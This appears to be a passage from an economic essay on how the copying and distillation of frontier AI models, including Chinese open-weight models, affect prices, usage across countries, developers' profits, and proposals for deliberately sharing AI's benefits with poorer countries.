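Published weights make this kind of competition possible because the developer cannot control who sells its model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a dozen companies offering Moonshot's Kimi K3, including American ones such as Together AI and DigitalOcean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is available only from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

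Data centres bring a different kind of local benefit, through jobs and taxes. Virginia is the largest data centre market in the world. In 2024, the state legislature's auditors found that a typical data centre building there needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. The taxes can matter more than the jobs. In the five Virginia localities with the most established industry, data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

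A country that runs a copied model at home gets some of this, but much of the money still goes abroad. The chat service for ten million people described earlier needs $86 million of chips, which comes to about $17 million a year if they last five years, and $5 million of electricity a year. More than three quarters of that yearly total goes to the chip seller, probably Nvidia. Copying a model therefore takes income from the American companies that make models, but American chipmakers may sell more.

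### How much innovators usually keep

Innovators rarely keep most of what their work is worth, even without foreign copying. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that they captured only about 2.2% of the total gains, as ITIF, a Washington think tank, notes. He used data on American business from 1948 to 2001. By his estimate, innovators initially received about 7% of the gains, and their profits then faded by about 20% a year as others caught up. A simplified formula shows how these figures fit together:

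share kept = a · r / (r + f)

Here a is the innovator's initial share, f is the yearly rate at which its profits fade, and r is the rate at which people discount future gains. A lasting gain of $1 a year is worth 1/r dollars today, while profits that start at a and fade at rate f are worth a/(r + f). Nordhaus's figures for a and f give 2.2% if r is about 9%.

| Initial share | Rate of fading per year | Share the innovator keeps |
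|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 4% |

If profit decays continuously at a rate of 100% a year, a little over a third of it is left after a year. That rate may be about right for a frontier model whose rivals match it within months.

AI companies could start with a much larger share than 7%. Only a few are at the frontier, and a company with a model that could do most office work or research might use it to compete with its customers instead of selling access. If it also kept the model private, rivals would find it harder to copy, and its profits would fade slowly. The third row is closest to that case. In the fourth row, copying reduces the maker's share to a quarter of its share in the third, and users get almost everything.

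Nordhaus's figure does not break down the gains by country. Rich customers and rival firms received part of the 98% that innovators did not keep, and poor countries may have received very little of that 98%.

### Prices per token and per task

Companies advertise prices per token, but customers want a finished task, and some models write far more tokens than others to complete one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip and AI industries, therefore considers cost per task the better measure.

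Kimi K3 charges three quarters as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its total bill is 1.7 times Sol's when the two models score the same. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, while Sol costs $4 and $20. Customers can choose how long Sol reasons before it answers, and at the setting where it matches Kimi K3's score, Sol writes about 20,000 tokens per task, compared with about 48,000 for Kimi K3.

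| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| July, highest settings | 57 points, $0.94 per task | 59 points, $1.04 per task |
| September, equal scores | 44 points, $2.00 per task | 44 points, $1.18 per task |
| September, highest settings | 44 points, $2.00 per task | 47 points, $1.99 per task |

The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The company changed its tests before September, so only comparisons within a row are fair. On the July tests, Kimi K3 was slightly cheaper and slightly worse than Sol. On the newer tests it was no longer cheaper, although neither model had changed.

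American companies then cut their prices. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $0.72 per task, down from $1.99. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November, every model with the best score for its cost per task came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. In 虎嗅网's December figures, Z.AI's GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as the higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

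Chinese developers kept their advantage longest among cheap models. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 points for about $0.028 per task. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 51 in July at $0.21, more than seven times as much. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found in November that OpenAI's models performed best at nearly every cost, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash slightly ahead at the lowest costs. The paper's test uses 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design and law, so it is a poor guide to what a shopkeeper needs.

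The American price cuts fit the idea that Chinese models forced prices down. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that in August OpenAI decided to cut the price of Luna by 80% and of its mid-sized Terra model by 20%, while Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI made the larger cut where DeepSeek was strongest. Luna's cut would bring its cost per task to about $0.04, close to V4 Flash's.

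But American companies were also undercutting each other's prices. In July, Grok 4.5 scored 54 at $0.31 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $0.99. Distillation accounts for only part of Chinese developers' progress, so not all of customers' savings come from copying.

Chinese companies have not kept much of the gain either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first models in 2025 and within a year supplied nearly a fifth of the tokens on the intermediary OpenRouter. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in May, and an unnamed insider told the state-run newspaper Global Times that DeepSeek was charging little more than the cost of electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). Some developers want to escape this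 competition, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes at least one Chinese company that has decided to charge frontier prices for frontier ability.

### Who uses which models

The countries that use AI most are often not the ones that make it. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Income matters more than having a frontier company. Across the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, 24.7% of working-age people used AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year.

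World Bank researchers found a much wider gap when they looked at the poorest countries separately. The second column gives their estimates for ChatGPT in spring 2025.

| Country income | Internet users who used ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | 24% |
| Upper middle | 5.8% |
| Lower middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

Many people in poor countries don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. Multiplying these figures by the share of internet users who use ChatGPT gives about 230 ChatGPT users per 1,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 2 per 1,000 in low-income ones.

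Some people who lack ChatGPT use a Chinese service instead. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and attributed this to DeepSeek's free chatbot and its partnerships with companies such as Huawei. DeepSeek's share was also high where American services are blocked or hard to pay for, at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. These shares are rough because Microsoft inferred usage from its own data, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. They also cover use of DeepSeek's own chatbot, which the company can withdraw, unlike a downloaded model.

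Downloaded models matter more to developers. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 to build its Sunflower models for 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national programme and Japan's Rakuten also started from Chinese weights. The Chilean-led Latam-GPT, Latin America's best-known joint project, used Meta's Llama instead, so a region can benefit from open weights without using a Chinese model.

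*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports more recent OpenRouter figures, but does not break them down by customers' country. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, customers used 86.7 trillion tokens from Chinese models, including 41 trillion from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 19.0 trillion from American models. The total was 172 trillion, so more than a third of the tokens are not attributed to either country's models in the article.

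Those figures exaggerate how much customers prefer Chinese models. OpenRouter attracts developers who switch easily between models, while large firms often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers also use cheap models for bulk work. Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of OpenRouter spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2, running on a local server, was as good as Claude for about 70% of daily work. People evidently still pay American prices for the other 30%.

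### Early arrival and light use

History suggests that poor countries will not catch up just by getting a technology sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies 25 major technologies of the past two centuries in 139 countries. For telephones, for example, it plots the number of lines relative to the size of each economy. The countries' curves have similar shapes but differ in when they start, which measures how long the technology took to arrive, and in how high they are, which measures how much the country used it afterwards.

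The average delay was 42 years. Delays shrank over time, most of all in poor countries, but the difference in use grew. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread and use of technology account for about 75% of this increase. Their estimate depends on an economic model, and they do not try to explain why use diverged, but it suggests that countries lose more by using a technology less than by getting it late. Suppose an AI system gives equal benefits each year for ten years. A country that gets it eight months late and then uses it fully receives 93% of the benefits, while one that gets it on the first day but uses it 47% as intensively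 receives 47%.

Copying mainly shortens the delay. It can increase use by lowering prices, but other obstacles remain.

Access to electricity is one limit on who gains from AI. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank and its partner agencies. A chatbot hosted abroad does not need a reliable local data centre, but its users still have to charge a phone and pay for data.

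Language affects both quality and price. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could require up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, so speakers of some languages paid more and waited longer for the same answer. Developers can reduce this problem. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, needed 33 tokens for a sample Gujarati sentence that had previously taken 145. Someone who has a model's weights can also train it on a neglected language, as Sunbird did, without waiting for an American company to decide that the market is worthwhile.

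Skills may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. It made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, possibly because they asked about harder problems. Results were better in a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, where secondary-school pupils used Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks with teachers guiding them. Their scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile.

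Both experiments used American models much weaker than today's free ones. The Kenyan owners who did worse would probably have gained more from a better adviser, or from help judging its advice, than from getting GPT-4 a few months earlier. For schools, copying a model may cost little compared with training the teachers.

### Could everyone lose?

If copying took away the profit from frontier research, companies might do less of it, and later users everywhere would have worse models. ITIF illustrates the general argument with medicines. Only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, so each success has to pay for about six failures. A price that looks excessive for one drug may be necessary to make the whole research programme worth funding. Maldonado applies similar reasoning to AI in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, warning that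 foreign competitors could close the gap by exploiting billions of dollars of American research.

How quickly rivals copy a model could determine whether its developer makes a profit. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model that it will replace after a year. The model brings in $300 million a month until a rival matches it, and $50 million a month afterwards. If the rival takes six months, the company brings in $2.1 billion and makes a small profit. If the rival takes four, the company brings in $1.6 billion and loses money.

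But a company can also face competition from a rival that hasn't copied its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. By 10 July, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point lower and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable. Kimi K3 appeared six days later. Even if American companies had blocked all foreign distillation, Anthropic would have had Fable's level of ability to itself for only about a month. Copying would probably do more damage to a company whose American rivals are far behind.

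Investment has also grown since copying became a public issue. DeepSeek's R1 caused American technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value in early 2025, as Gul recalls. Yet Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital investment that year, up from about $230 billion in 2024, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend roughly $650 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion eleven months later. By July 2026, some American AI companies were valued at close to a trillion dollars, DW reported.

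This is good evidence that copying has not yet stopped investment, but much weaker evidence that it does no harm. Investment might have grown faster without copying, and most of the capital spending went on data centres that also serve customers. Kai-Fu Lee, who chairs the Beijing AI company 01.AI, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would already be making enormous profits if Chinese open models did not exist, according to Bloomberg. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public this year. Public investors may be less patient about profits than private ones have been, so copying could still hurt research.

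Everyone could also lose if copying spreads dangerous abilities. Maldonado warns that a copy without the original's safeguards could help people develop weapons or attack computer systems. Poor countries could be hit hardest, because their hospitals are slower to repair their software and their health services are less able to cope with an epidemic.

How much weight this deserves depends on how much publishing a model raises the chance of a pandemic, which nobody has measured. If publishing one model brought a billion people benefits worth $50 each, the total would be $50 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated the output lost to Covid-19 at nearly $14 trillion. The expected harm would therefore exceed the benefit if publication raised the chance of a similar pandemic by more than about 0.36 percentage points. If it raised the chance by a tenth of that, the benefit would be ten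 times the expected harm, though people who would give up almost any benefit to avoid a pandemic might still object.

The calculation applies to each model separately. It gives little reason to restrict a model that can translate and teach but provides no more biological knowledge than a textbook. A developer could also remove the most dangerous knowledge before publication, or delay release until defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find. Chinese developers would have to agree to such limits too, and their agreement matters more because copying brings them closer to dangerous abilities.

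### Sharing on purpose

In medicine, too, copying and deliberate sharing have worked together. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a copied three-drug HIV treatment for $350 a year, when the patented drugs cost more than $10,000. The low price alone did not get the drugs to most patients, and in 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment. Then the Global Fund and the American government's PEPFAR programme began paying for drugs and clinics on a large scale, and by 2010 the number was about 5 million.

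AI companies and governments have several ways to share deliberately, and they differ in who pays and who can stop.

| Method | Who benefits | Who pays | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied open weights | Anyone with chips or a willing cloud company | The developer, and partly the owner of any teacher model | Nobody for existing copies; the developer for new versions |
| Subsidised access | People with a phone and internet in chosen markets | The AI company or a sponsor | The company or its government |
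| Licensed distillation | Approved companies and their customers | The company that buys the licence | The owner of the teacher model, for future training |
| Windfall clause | Potentially everyone | Shareholders of an extremely profitable company | The company, if courts do not enforce its promise |
| International fund | Countries the fund selects | Governments, companies and other donors | Each donor, when it next decides whether to pay |

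Subsidised access is the quickest to arrange. In November 2025, OpenAI gave people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month. Such an offer can reach millions of people who couldn't run a model themselves. But OpenAI chose a huge market where it wanted customers, and a company has less commercial reason to make the same offer in Chad. The American government can also end foreign access, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

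Licensed distillation would let others build their own models with the leader's consent. Sequoia Capital proposes that American companies sell verified buyers the right to train on their models' answers, with a delay, audits and restrictions on the most sensitive biology and hacking skills. Buyers would pay the teacher model's owner, which answers part of the incentive objection. Sequoia's proposal is meant for companies in Western and allied countries, so most poor countries would benefit only if those companies published their models or sold them cheaply.

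In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise, before anyone knows which of them will become rich, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned, so the promise costs nothing today. If a company made $2 trillion in annual profit and owed a fifth of everything above $1.2 trillion, it would pay $160 billion, or nearly $20 for each person on Earth. Copying makes such a payment less likely, because a company whose rivals quickly match its models will not earn $2 trillion. People would then benefit through lower prices instead, and those who cannot use AI would benefit much less.

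An international fund could pay for the skills, data and affordable computing that developing countries would still need after copying a model. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund for this purpose. For the ten-million-user chat service, chips and five years of electricity cost about $11 per user. At that price, $3 billion would cover about 270 million people, provided they had phones, connections and a model that worked in their language. This estimate excludes any charge for the model, which will be free only if somebody keeps publishing good ones.
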